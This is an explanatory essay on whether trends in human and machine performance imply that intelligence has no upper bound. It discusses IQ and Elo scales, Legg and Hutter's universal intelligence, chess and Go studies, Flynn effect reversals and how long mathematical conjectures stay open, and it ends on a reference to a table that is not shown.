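# Do capability trends show that intelligence has no upper bound?

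## What does it mean to say that intelligence has no upper bound?

In most of this debate, intelligence broadly means the ability to solve problems, learn, plan and reach goals. An upper bound on intelligence would be a level of ability that no person, machine or future system could exceed. Performance on hard mental tasks has risen for a long time, first among people and more recently among machines, and some observers take this as a sign that intelligence has no upper bound.

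Few people say outright that capability trends show intelligence has no upper bound. The inference is usually implicit in a forecast. Mike Brock's essay *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* (2026) quotes two examples. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. A logarithm grows ever more slowly but without limit, so on a literal reading, enough hardware could produce any level of intelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, likened successive GPT models to a preschooler, an elementary schooler and a smart high schooler, and held that human-level AI by 2027 required "merely trend extrapolation of straight lines". Both men treat the trend as safe to extend, though neither says it continues forever.

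How safely a trend can be extrapolated depends on the shape of its curve. Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage in each period, so a quantity that grows by 7% a year doubles about every ten years. A logistic curve starts out almost exponential, then bends and flattens at a ceiling, forming a stretched S. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* illustrates both with bacteria, which multiply exponentially until they reach the side of the petri dish. Their growth then slows towards zero as the food runs out or, in the worse case, the population collapses. A plateau, a stretch in which measured performance stops rising, may mark a ceiling or may only reflect a temporary shortage of money, data or interest.

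### Four claims about a ceiling

People who argue about limits to intelligence often deny different things. The strongest position is that intelligence has no maximum even in principle, so ability could pass any given level. More people criticize this position than openly defend it. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, attributes it to believers in superhuman AI in his essay *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He replies that he finds no evidence for an infinite scale, since every other physical dimension known to science is finite.

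A more modest view, much more common among people who worry about AI, is that a ceiling exists but lies far above the best humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend it in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that intelligence runs into limits and bottlenecks but deny that these will "conveniently" stop AI near the human level, and they note that machines lack some of the limitations of biological brains. Yudkowsky had earlier written in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that general AI "will not be upper-bounded by human ability or human learning speed". The novelist Hugh Howey doubts that runaway intelligence is possible, but in *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?* he still expects machines to level off "at some multiple beyond us". All three writers expect a good deal of headroom,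 which is the distance between the best performance so far and the ceiling.

The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Limits of Intelligence* (2025) that intelligence is limited by how much reality there is to understand, and guesses that humans are "about nine tenths of the way there". He allows that an alien mind might surpass ours somewhat, but not colossally. Kelly (2017) only raised the possibility that humans are at the maximum, asking what evidence anyone had that they were not. He has since become more open on the question. In *Without a theory of intelligence* (2026), he complains that nobody can say whether today's language models have come 1 percent or 90 percent of the way to what is physically possible on their chips.

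Brock rejects a premise that the other positions seem to share, that intelligence comes in amounts. He argues that nobody has justified this assumption. If he is right, asking how much intelligence is possible may be meaningless, as it would be for nationality.

Evidence for one of these positions is easily mistaken for evidence for another. If a machine beats every human at a task, human performance is not the ceiling for that task, but there may still be a higher one. Whether intelligence has a ceiling is also a separate question from its returns, meaning how much more each further gain in intelligence achieves. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that gains in intelligence may not always lead directly to gains in power. Ability could rise without limit while its useful results levelled off, or it could approach a ceiling where even a small final gain was very valuable.

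### Christiano's answer

In October 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Paul Christiano whether intelligence has an upper bound, in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. Christiano had led the language model alignment team at OpenAI and was then head of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems safe. He answered off the cuff that it depends on what one means by intelligence, and said the question reminded him of asking whether there is an upper bound on strength, which also comes in many forms.

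He then fixed the amount of computation. There are only finitely many possible sets of 10^40 operations, so for any particular notion of "best", one of them is the best. This reasoning needs no data. If a machine picks each operation from a menu of k instructions, it can run at most k^(10^40) different sequences. That number is huge but finite, and any finite collection of scores has a highest score, even if several programs share it. So there is a ceiling for any given resources, but the argument doesn't show how high it is or how anyone would find a program that reaches it.

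Christiano thought intelligence probably has no bound if computation and program length are unlimited. An infinite collection can lack a largest member in two ways. The numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on eventually pass any mark, while 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keep rising but never get past 1. So even if something smarter is always possible, intelligence could still have a ceiling. People who infer that there is no ceiling because something smarter is always possible are assuming that intelligence resembles the first sequence, usually without giving a reason to rule out the second.

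Christiano's last case was a small box somewhere in the universe that takes in information and puts out actions to serve a fixed goal. Some way of responding to each input serves that goal best, so in this sense he did think there was an upper bound, but one "not saturatable in the physical universe", meaning that no real machine could reach it. To find the best responses, the box would almost certainly have to simulate every possible universe it might be in. He guessed that this would be double-exponentially slow, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially. For example, 2^(2^n) already has 309 digits when n is 10.

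His argument about a fixed budget of operations requires a definition of "best", but any definition will work. The usual ones differ greatly in what they could reveal about an upper bound on intelligence.

### IQ, and the objection that intelligence is not a quantity

An IQ is a deviation score, which measures how far a person's result is from the average of a reference group. Testers set the average at 100, and on most modern tests 15 points equal one standard deviation, the usual statistical unit of spread. Because IQ compares people with each other, if everyone improved by the same amount, the average would return to 100 once testers updated the reference group. The highest score also depends on the size of the population. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of eight billion people will be about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, at an IQ near 195. That figure would be the same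 whether or not the person was close to the limits of possible thought, so IQ cannot show an absolute ceiling.

Brock bases his objection on this feature. He points out that the scale has no zero, and that a person who scores 140 does not have twice the intelligence of a person who scores 70, because nobody has defined what "twice" would mean. He borrows his test from the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1997 that the instances of a true quantity can be both ordered and added together. Length meets this test, since two metres consist of one metre plus another. Michell complained that psychologists had assigned numbers to mental attributes without first checking whether those attributes had any such structure. Brock compares the scores to the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which scratches which. Topaz, corundum and diamond are each one step apart on that scale, but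 corundum is about twice as hard as topaz, and diamond is about four times as hard as corundum.

This objection seriously weakens the case for extending straight lines on charts of intelligence. The straightness of such a line is meaningful only if equal steps on the axis stand for equal amounts of intelligence. Otherwise, one could bend the line by stretching or squeezing the axis. But the objection weakens the idea of a ceiling less than Brock's title suggests, because a maximum requires only an order. For example, a mineralogist could establish that diamond is at the top of the Mohs scale by testing which minerals scratch which, with no notion of an amount of hardness.

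A more radical version of the objection denies that intelligence can be ranked at all. In 2017, Kelly challenged his readers to rank several animals by intelligence, including an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. No one has a measure that would do this, and squirrels are better than people at remembering where they put several thousand acorns. The philosopher Tim Crane goes further in *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, an interview with Arnold (2026). Crane regards "intelligent" as a word of evaluation, like "moral" or "rational", which we apply to thoughts and actions according to context. On this view, intelligence has no hidden nature to discover, and no single scale ranks people, machines and animals. He concludes that there is no such thing as superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a February 2026 paper on the website of the philosopher Eric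 Schwitzgebel, treats general intelligence as success at many kinds of goals in many kinds of surroundings, and holds that it "defies nonarbitrary reduction to a single linear quantity". The paper predicts that AI systems will continue to combine superhuman feats with errors that few humans would make.

The blogger Scott Alexander answers such objections in *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson*. He argues that concepts are "bundles of useful correlations". Mike Tyson is stronger than Alexander's grandmother, for example, even though strength has no pure essence. Charles Spearman reported such correlations for human intelligence in 1904, finding that children who scored high on one sort of mental test usually scored high on others. It is less clear whether the same abilities correlate in machines, and the uneven profile that Schwitzgebel's site describes is a reason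 for doubt. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that intelligence is not a simple scalar but observe that humans still outclass chimpanzees.

That last reply seems right but incomplete. If one system does better than another at every mental task, it ranks higher however one weighs the tasks, so Crane's step from "no single scale" to "no superintelligence" looks too quick. If each system does better at some tasks, the ranking depends on the weights, and there may be no fact about which is smarter. In either case, we can still ask whether particular abilities have limits. Kelly himself believes that each dimension of cognition has one. Chess, arithmetic and theorem proving can each have a ceiling, or lack one, even if "intelligence" as a whole doesn't refer to anything that could have or lack one.

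### Elo ratings

For games there is a better instrument than a deviation score. An Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, is a score for players in which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected result. If a player's rating exceeds the opponent's by d points, the expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth one half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Equally rated players have d = 0 and an expected score of one half. A lead of 200 points raises the expected score to about 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 10/11, or about 0.91, which means odds of 10 to 1. Every further 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so a lead of 800 means odds of 100 to 1.

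The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would change no prediction, so Elo has no more of a natural zero than IQ does. But Elo is much better than IQ for tracking progress over time, because a new chess program can play an old one that hasn't changed, whereas an IQ scale would be reset to its average. The formula also sets no maximum rating. As the rating gap grows, the stronger player's expected score approaches 1 without reaching it, so the formula always allows for a player 400 points stronger, though whether such a player could exist depends on the game.

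### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter made the most ambitious attempt at an absolute measure of intelligence in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They surveyed existing definitions and distilled them into one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, building on a theory Hutter had already developed.

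An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that responds to those actions with observations and a reward, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter give the example of a guessing game in which two coins are tossed and the agent earns a reward if it correctly guesses whether they will show 0, 1 or 2 heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess 1. If they are biased, a good agent notices the bias after some rounds and changes its guess. Almost any task can be described this way, including chess, where the reward comes at the end of the game. Legg and Hutter require that the rewards in any one environment never add up to more than 1. The agent's value in an environment, V, is the total reward it can expect there, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

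The "wide range" is every environment that a computer program could describe. There are infinitely many, and an infinite list cannot give each the same positive weight, so Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity. They measure the complexity K of an environment as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some chosen reference computer, and each additional bit halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts for 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description for about a millionth. The justification is Occam's razor, the principle that among explanations which fit the data one should prefer the simplest. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

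Υ(π) = the sum, over all environments μ, of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

No agent can score above 1 on this sum, because the way programs are coded guarantees that the weights add up to at most 1, and no V exceeds 1. Legg and Hutter identify the highest-scoring agent as AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in, updates the probability of each as observations arrive, and picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. It resembles the box that Christiano imagined, and likewise no computer can run it, because the complexity K is uncomputable.

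Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied the highest possible scores under a slightly different version of the measure. No agent scores a full 1, because one of the environments gives no reward whatever the agent does. No computable agent matches AIXI's score, but a computable agent can come as close as one likes by storing AIXI's first moves in a lookup table long enough that later rewards hardly matter. So for every computable agent there is a better one, yet all of them stay below a fixed ceiling, just as the sequence 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps rising but stays below 1. This closeness means little in practice because the table quickly becomes too large to build. Even if the environment could send only two different signals at each step, a table for 200 steps would need about 10^60 entries.

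This does not prove that intelligence in the ordinary sense has a ceiling. Legg and Hutter's scale stops at 1 because they capped the rewards. A more substantial result is that some agent does best on their weighted average, but that average depends on the choice of weights, which has drawn most of the criticism. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits determine nearly all of the score.

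The choice of reference computer causes a more serious problem. Legg and Hutter knew this choice could change the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference computer was simple. Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be large. They constructed a reference computer that gives a very short description, and therefore an enormous weight, to environments where any departure from a chosen policy leads to zero reward forever. Any computable policy can be chosen, even doing nothing, and it will score close to the maximum. A similar construction makes AIXI score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter call such computers unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one.

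The agent that does best on average may not be the best one on Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that some agents certainly outdo AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. The measure also gives no figure for how far above humans an agent could score. Legg and Hutter expected people to do well in very simple environments but could not say how they would do in complex ones, since much of the human brain specialises in handling input from human senses. They thought a person might not score very far above some existing learning algorithms.

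## Has human mental performance stopped improving?

People got better at many hard mental tasks during the twentieth century, but recent trends are mixed. Elite chess players' moves stopped improving in the early 2010s, and average IQ scores have levelled off or fallen in several countries. Professional Go players, by contrast, suddenly began to play better in 2017. What these trends imply about a human ceiling depends on their causes. The best performance can rise because human brains change, training improves, people get better tools, or more people try.

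### A century of chess moves

Chess has an unusually good historical record. Its rules have been stable since the nineteenth century and tournament players write down every move, so a computer can grade a game from 1890 by the same standard as one from last week. In *Life cycle patterns of cognitive performance over the long run*, Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020) studied more than 24,000 games played by world champions and their opponents between 1890 and 2014. They compared over 1.6 million moves with the choices of Stockfish 8, a chess engine (a program that searches for the best move) whose Elo rating of more than 3,200 put it well above any human. They left out the opening and closing sequences that players know by heart. They measured performance by how often a player chose the engine's move.

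Players chose the engine's move more and more often over the whole period. Performance "increased steadily over the course of the twentieth century", according to the study as quoted in Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020), and it rose faster in the 1990s. Individual players improved quickly until their early twenties and peaked at about 35. Players born later did better than their predecessors had at the same age and reached their best level sooner.

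Strittmatter and his co-authors found that the gains depended on birth cohort, that is, on when a player had grown up. A discovery that helped everybody at once would have improved veterans' play along with teenagers'. They suggest that later generations had gained more experience by any given age, possibly because digital technology had changed how people learn chess. A teenager in the 1990s could play a strong opponent at any hour on a computer. LMU's *Better than our predecessors* (2020), an announcement from Sunde's university in Munich, goes further and presents the result as a gain in the mental capacity of today's 30-year-olds. A sample of world champions and their opponents is weak support for such a broad claim. Sunde also said that the model cannot show whether the trend will continue.

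*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024), a larger study, found a smaller rise. It analysed 11.6 million decisions from 1985 to 2021 by the top 20 players of each year, the top 20 under 20 and the top 20 over 65. Between the mid-1990s and 2010, the overall top 20 increased their share of optimal moves by about 2%, whereas Strittmatter and colleagues had reported more than 8%. Bilalić and his co-authors suspect that the earlier figure was higher because it covered only champions and their opponents. But they found a sudden jump among the young players around 1999.

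Computers are a plausible cause of that jump. Bilalić and colleagues cite a comparison by Gaessler and Piezunka of West German and Soviet players in the 1980s. The West Germans could buy chess computers, while the Soviets mostly could not. The West Germans improved more, but only if they were weaker than the machine. By that logic, the best players had little to learn from computers until about 2002, when the engines on sale began to match them. Bilalić and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.75 between the top 20 players' accuracy and the rating of the best available engine. This is weaker evidence than it looks, since any two quantities that rise over the same decades will correlate. Bilalić and colleagues describe their case for the influence of computers as largely circumstantial.

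The accuracy of the top players levelled off in the early 2010s and dipped in 2020 and 2021. Bilalić and colleagues mention a shift to faster tournament games and many people playing from home during the pandemic as possible reasons for the dip. The plateau may also come partly from the measure, since accuracy can't exceed 100% and some players had already averaged 97% over a year. Stockfish 16, the engine used to grade them, has a rating of over 3,550, while Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, had 2,851. By the Elo formula, Carlsen could expect fewer than two points from a hundred games against it. So the last three percent of accuracy makes a large difference to playing strength, and elite players have levelled off well below the level that engines already reach.

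### Do old chess ratings mean the same as new ones?

Anatoly Karpov topped the world rankings in 1981 with a rating of 2,695. Thirty years later, 45 players were rated 2,700 or higher. Many chess fans concluded that ratings had inflated like a currency. Elo ratings only measure players relative to each other, so they can't be used to tell whether the whole pool has become weaker or stronger.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, tested this by judging the moves instead of the results. They collected games from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s in which both players had ratings within 10 points of a round number such as 2,500. They then used the chess engine Rybka 3 to evaluate every reasonable move in each position. If five moves are about equally good, each should have roughly a 20% chance of being played, but if one move is clearly best, most players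 will find it, and strong players will find it more often than weak ones. From the moves played, Regan and Haworth estimated how well players at each rating distinguished good moves from slightly worse ones, and how consistently they avoided bad ones. They found little or no rating inflation.

A follow-up by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, *Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, converted these estimates into a rating based on moves alone. Players officially rated 2,500 scored 2,547 in the late 1970s and 2,528 in the late 2000s. That gap is too small to mean much given the method's precision, so the higher ratings of Karpov's successors reflected better play.

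Since the method needs only a record of the moves, it also works for players who died before Elo ratings existed. Howard Staunton, a leading player of the 1840s, gets 1,940 for his major matches. The New York tournament of 1927 gets 2,580, and the Bilbao tournament of 2010 gets 2,906. But figures for single events vary widely. Karpov gets 2,569 for a tournament at Linares in 1993 and 2,917 for the same tournament a year later. Rybka, the engine used to evaluate the moves, also probably played at a level of only 2,650 to 2,700 as Regan and Haworth set it up, so its evaluations of the very best humans are doubtful. The long upward trend is therefore more trustworthy than any particular comparison between champions.

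The scale has been less stable at lower ratings. According to *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023), the ratings of players below 2,000, who make up about 85% of the list, have become less accurate at predicting results since 2008. The problem was deflation, although fans had feared inflation. Sonas (2024), in *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, describes the remedy that FIDE, the international chess federation, adopted largely at his suggestion. In March 2024 FIDE raised every rating below 2,000 by 40% of its distance from 2,000, a formula published by ChessBase. A player rated 1,500 gained 200 points overnight, so a chart of club players' ratings across that date would show a jump that did not come from better play.

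### Why records rise even if nobody improves

Part of the growth at the top of chess comes from the number of players. Regan and colleagues found that the number of players rated at least 2,203, roughly master level, followed a logistic curve that growth in the player population alone could explain. The curve flattened at about 22,250 players, and there were already almost 21,000. This is a ceiling on the number of masters and doesn't show how well the best of them can play.

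A larger pool makes the best player better even if the typical player stays the same. Suppose that people attempt some task one after another, and that each result is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The first attempt is automatically a record. The second beats it with probability 1/2. The third is the best of three with probability 1/3, and in general attempt number n sets a record with probability 1/n. Over 100 attempts, the expected number of records is

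1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

A thousand attempts produce about 7.5 records and a million produce about 14. New records become rarer but never stop. After 100 attempts, the next 100 still have an even chance of including a new record, because the best of all 200 is equally likely to fall in either half.

This calculation does not depend on the shape of the distribution, as long as ties are impossible. A series of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1 will also contain about five records, though no number can exceed 1. So new human records do not show that ability is rising or that it has no ceiling.

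The size of the improvement depends on how ability is distributed. If ability follows a bell curve, a person who is one in a billion is 6.0 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 6.3 for one in eight billion. On an IQ scale, those are scores of 190 and 195. The world's population grew from about one billion to eight billion over the last two centuries or so, which on this calculation raised the top score by only about five points.

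Small pools gain much more from growth. The one-in-a-thousand person is 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the one-in-a-million person is almost 4.8 above it, a difference of 25 IQ points. When a game spreads from a thousand serious players to a million, its champion should therefore be much better, even if nobody trains any harder. This could explain much of the early progress in chess and other competitive pursuits, including sports.

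Growth in the number of players probably can't account for all of the improvement. Bilalić and colleagues put one standard deviation among rated chess players at 300 to 350 Elo points, which places Staunton's 1,940 about two and a half standard deviations below a modern player with 2,800. To close that gap through numbers alone, the pool would have had to grow from, say, one thousand serious players to nearly a hundred million. This estimate is rough, since the spread of today's ratings reflects experience as well as talent, but it suggests that modern players also benefit from what earlier ones worked out and wrote down.

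The timing of records can also point to a cause other than the number of players. Bobby Fischer became the youngest chess grandmaster in 1958, at 15 and a half, and his record stood for 33 years. Judit Polgár broke it in 1991 by about two months. By 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. Independent draws from a fixed distribution would rarely produce such a long wait followed by such a rapid fall, unless the number of attempts had suddenly risen sharply. Something else must have changed in the 1990s, and databases, engines and the internet are the obvious candidates. Since 2002 the record has fallen by only about three more months.

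Group averages can also understate improvement at the top. *Move-by-Move Dynamics of the Advantage in Chess Matches Reveals Population-Level Learning* charts ratings at the Chess Olympiad, a team tournament between countries. The average rating hardly changed after 1970, while the spread increased fivefold and the number of new grandmasters kept growing. The average can stay flat while the top players get stronger if more weak players also take part.

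### Go after AlphaGo

The board game Go offers the best evidence on what a human plateau means. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and strong Go engines became freely available soon afterwards. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, used such an engine to grade over 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. They compared the player's estimated chance of winning after each move played with the chance after the engine's preferred move. The professionals' decisions improved significantly after superhuman engines arrived. Players also made previously unrecorded moves more often, and these moves became more strongly associated with good decisions.

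Bilalić and colleagues summarise two related studies. Choi and co-authors found that decision quality in Go was fairly steady until a free engine was released in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two points higher in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. Shin and colleagues studied professionals who had no access to the engine when it came out because they were doing military service required by Korean law. These players did not improve significantly, while those who were not serving did. This makes it much harder to argue that Go players would have improved in those years anyway.

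Some of this improvement may be imitation. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that, over 300 years of games, humans gradually came to choose the same moves as an engine similar to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's successor, and that the agreement rose steeply after 2017. When players learn from engines and are scored by their agreement with one, a copied habit counts as progress even if the player doesn't understand it. But the engines are so much stronger than people that copying them is usually a good idea, and players have to remember what they learned because they may not consult an engine during a game.

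Professional Go players had devoted their lives to the game, yet their play had been on a plateau for decades. Two years of learning from stronger AI programs were enough to improve it, even though human brains changed little between 2016 and 2019. A long plateau among dedicated experts is therefore weak evidence that they have reached the limit of human ability. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, drew a similar lesson after losing to AlphaGo in 2017. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes him as saying that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go".

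The new plateau is more informative than the old one. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the Elo formula, that gap implies odds of more than a thousand to one in AlphaGo Zero's favor. People now train with superhuman engines every day and remain far weaker than them, which suggests a limit on how much of the engines' skill people can learn, at least with current teaching methods.

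Elite chess players saw no comparable improvement from the new engines of the late 2010s. Bilalić and colleagues point out that chess programs had already overtaken humans by the mid-2000s, so players had excellent programs to learn from before the neural networks arrived. In Go, the best program was rated only about 2,000, far below the leading professionals, until a vastly superior one suddenly appeared. Chess players may also have had less left to learn. They can still learn from machines, though. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, a paper from August 2026, mentions grandmasters who applied strategic concepts from an AI system after seeing only a few examples. The paper adds that games remain a rare case of machines shaping how people solve problems.

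### The rise and fall of IQ scores

A larger pool of competitors helps produce a better champion, but a larger population doesn't by itself raise the average, so IQ scores are a useful check. Because IQ tests are periodically reset to keep the same average score, testers can compare generations by giving an old test to a new generation and scoring it against the old reference group.

*One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined 271 samples from 31 countries, with almost 4 million participants tested between 1909 and 2013. Overall IQ rose by 0.28 points a year, or about 28 points in a century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after James Flynn, who documented it systematically in the 1980s. Scores for fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, rose by 0.41 points a year. Scores for crystallized intelligence, which draws on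 vocabulary and other acquired knowledge, rose by 0.21 points a year.

Taken literally, a gain of 28 points means that the average person of a century ago would score about 72 today, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. It is hard to believe that such people ran the farms, factories and governments of the time, so the scores probably overstate the change in general intelligence. *To g or Not to g*, a 2026 study of 1,187 American children who took intelligence tests between 1957 and 1999, supports this. The gains varied greatly between subtests and were not proportional to how well each subtest reflects g, the general factor that psychologists infer from the correlations between tests.

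A higher average need not mean better performance at the top either. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues (2025), in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, note that earlier researchers had found larger gains among low scorers than among high scorers, sometimes almost twice as large. Better nutrition and medical care would have this effect if they mainly helped children who had previously gone without. They would also stop raising scores once nearly every child had them. The University of Vienna's *Changing intelligence test performance*, which announced Pietschnig and Voracek's results, gives this as a possible reason why IQ gains had slowed in recent decades. If so, the slowdown reflects a limit on what those improvements can do, and some other change might still raise scores.

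In some countries scores have fallen. *Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (Bratsberg and Rogeberg, 2018) found that Norwegian men's average scores on a compulsory test for military service rose between the 1962 and 1975 birth years and then declined. The World Economic Forum's *IQs are falling* (2018) reports that men born in 1991 scored five points below those born in 1975. Scores therefore fell by about three points per decade, as fast as they had risen for most of the century.

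Some researchers worried that the decline was happening because less able parents were having more children, which would reduce the population's genetic potential. Bratsberg and Rogeberg tested this by comparing brothers. Full brothers inherit their genes from the same parents, and the younger does not systematically get a worse selection, so a decline caused by genes should appear between families but not between brothers. They found that it also appeared between brothers.

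Bratsberg (2019) explains in *Norwegian IQ scores are falling*, a plain-language account, that the decline between brothers at first looked much smaller than the decline between families. Later-born sons tend to score lower anyway, and the size of that difference had changed over time. The brothers of very high scorers also tend to score closer to the average. Towards the end of the period, more men had no score, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, which inflated the raw averages. Once the researchers adjusted for these effects, the trends within and between families matched. Genes therefore explain neither the rise nor the fall in Norwegian scores, but the researchers could not identify which environmental changes were responsible.

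More recent results are mixed. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish men, cites reversals of the upward trend in 13 countries across Africa, Europe and the Americas. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, found that German secondary school students lost about five points per decade in reasoning with figures. But Oberleiter and another team found gains on all twelve subtests between 1992 and 2007 in a sample of 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers. Of the three subtests still in use in 2016, scores over the whole period rose on two and fell on one, verbal analogies. The sample was small and highly selected, so it is a poor guide to the general population.

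Results for American adults are similarly mixed. According to Northwestern University's *Americans’ IQ scores are lower in some areas, higher in one* (2023), scores on a free online test fell between 2006 and 2018 in every category except mental rotation of three-dimensional objects, where they rose. The researchers warned that this "doesn't mean their mental ability is lower". People chose whether to take the test, so the mix of participants could also have changed.

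Changes in the tests may explain some of the reversals. *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, a 2026 review, reports that the Norwegian decline was sharpest in arithmetic and vocabulary. Young Norwegians do arithmetic on their phones, and some of the test's words are out of date. The review also cites recent work that attributes much of the Norwegian trend to changes in how the test functions and to growing specialisation. Someone who has never practised long division will do worse on an old arithmetic test, but may have spent that time on something the test doesn't measure.

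The rise and fall of IQ scores are therefore weak evidence about how capable a human brain could become. Both happened too quickly for evolution to be a likely cause, and the Norwegian comparison suggests that the environment caused both.

### Does ability stop mattering at the top?

Even if the most able people were becoming more able, this might make little difference to what they achieve. According to the threshold hypothesis, an old idea in psychology, intelligence helps up to a level often put at an IQ of about 120, and beyond that success depends on creativity, persistence and luck. If that were true, achievement could level off within the existing human range of intelligence, even if intelligence could increase much further.

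The best evidence against the threshold hypothesis comes from the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971 and David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow later led. Its researchers looked for children of about 13 in the top 1% of mathematical ability and gave them the SAT, an entrance exam for American universities. The SAT was hard enough to separate the excellent from the extraordinary, whereas too many of these children would have got nearly everything right on ordinary school tests.

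Park, Lubinski and Benbow (2008), in *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity*, followed 1,586 of these children for more than 25 years. The higher they scored on the mathematics section at 13, the more likely they were to have a patent or a scientific publication as adults. This was true even among people with the same level of degree, so longer study does not fully explain the difference. Wai, Lubinski and Benbow (2005), in *Creativity and Occupational Accomplishments Among Intellectually Precocious Youths*, had already found that differences within the top 1% predicted doctorates, income, patents and tenure at leading American universities.

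These results are less surprising given how wide the top 1% is. It begins at an IQ of about 135, and the one-in-eight-billion person would be near 195. That 60-point gap is as large as the one between 75 and 135, a range in which nobody doubts that ability matters.

The follow-ups do not prove that ability alone made the difference. Children with the highest scores may also have been more interested in mathematics, or had parents and teachers who pushed them harder. A single patent is also a modest standard of creativity. Still, the studies show no sign of a threshold within the top 1% above which higher scores stop predicting greater achievement, at least of the kinds the researchers counted. They can't show what would happen at levels of ability higher than anyone alive has.

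## How fast has human mathematics advanced?

Mathematics has a longer record than chess ratings or IQ tests. Until about 2024, people produced nearly all of it, sometimes using computers for routine calculations, so the record up to then mostly reflects what human minds can do. The speed of progress is hard to judge because theorems have no common unit of size. One solution is to measure how long conjectures, which are statements proposed as true but not yet proved, stay open.

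### How long conjectures stay open

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) reports such a measurement by the research group AI Impacts. In 2014 the group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when each was proposed and when, if ever, it was resolved. It updated the list in 2020.

Averaging the waiting times of only the solved conjectures would make mathematics look too fast, because it leaves out those still open. AI Impacts therefore estimated a survival curve, which gives the fraction of conjectures still open at each age. Medical researchers use the same method when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Suppose mathematicians solved two of four conjectures, one after 10 years and one after 30, and the other two are still open at ages 20 and 40. At age 10 the curve drops to 3/4. The 20-year-old conjecture leaves the count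 after age 20, since nobody knows what will happen to it later. At age 30 only two conjectures remain in the count, and the solution of one of them halves the curve to 3/8. The method thus estimates that 3/8 of conjectures stay open for more than 30 years, while the solved conjectures alone would suggest that none do.

The real curve is close to exponential decay with a half-life of about 100 years. This means that half the conjectures are still open after a century and a quarter after two. It also means that a conjecture's chance of being solved in the next year, about 0.7%, is the same whether it is new or two centuries old. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the prime numbers are distributed, dates from 1859, which was 167 years before 2026. The expected share of conjectures still open at that age is

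(1/2)^(167/100) ≈ 0.31

or about 31%. So its long resistance did not make the Riemann hypothesis an outlier among famous problems.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, also started from Wikipedia. They found usable dates for 144 conjectures, of which 60 were closed and 84 open. The simplest model that fitted gave each conjecture a constant 1% chance of being closed each year, or an average wait of 100 years. That corresponds to a half-life of only about 69 years, because a few very long waits pull the average up. The 100 years in the AI Impacts study is itself a half-life, rounded down from a fitted value of 117. The table shows how much these differences matter for the Riemann hypothesis and for Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 357 years to prove.

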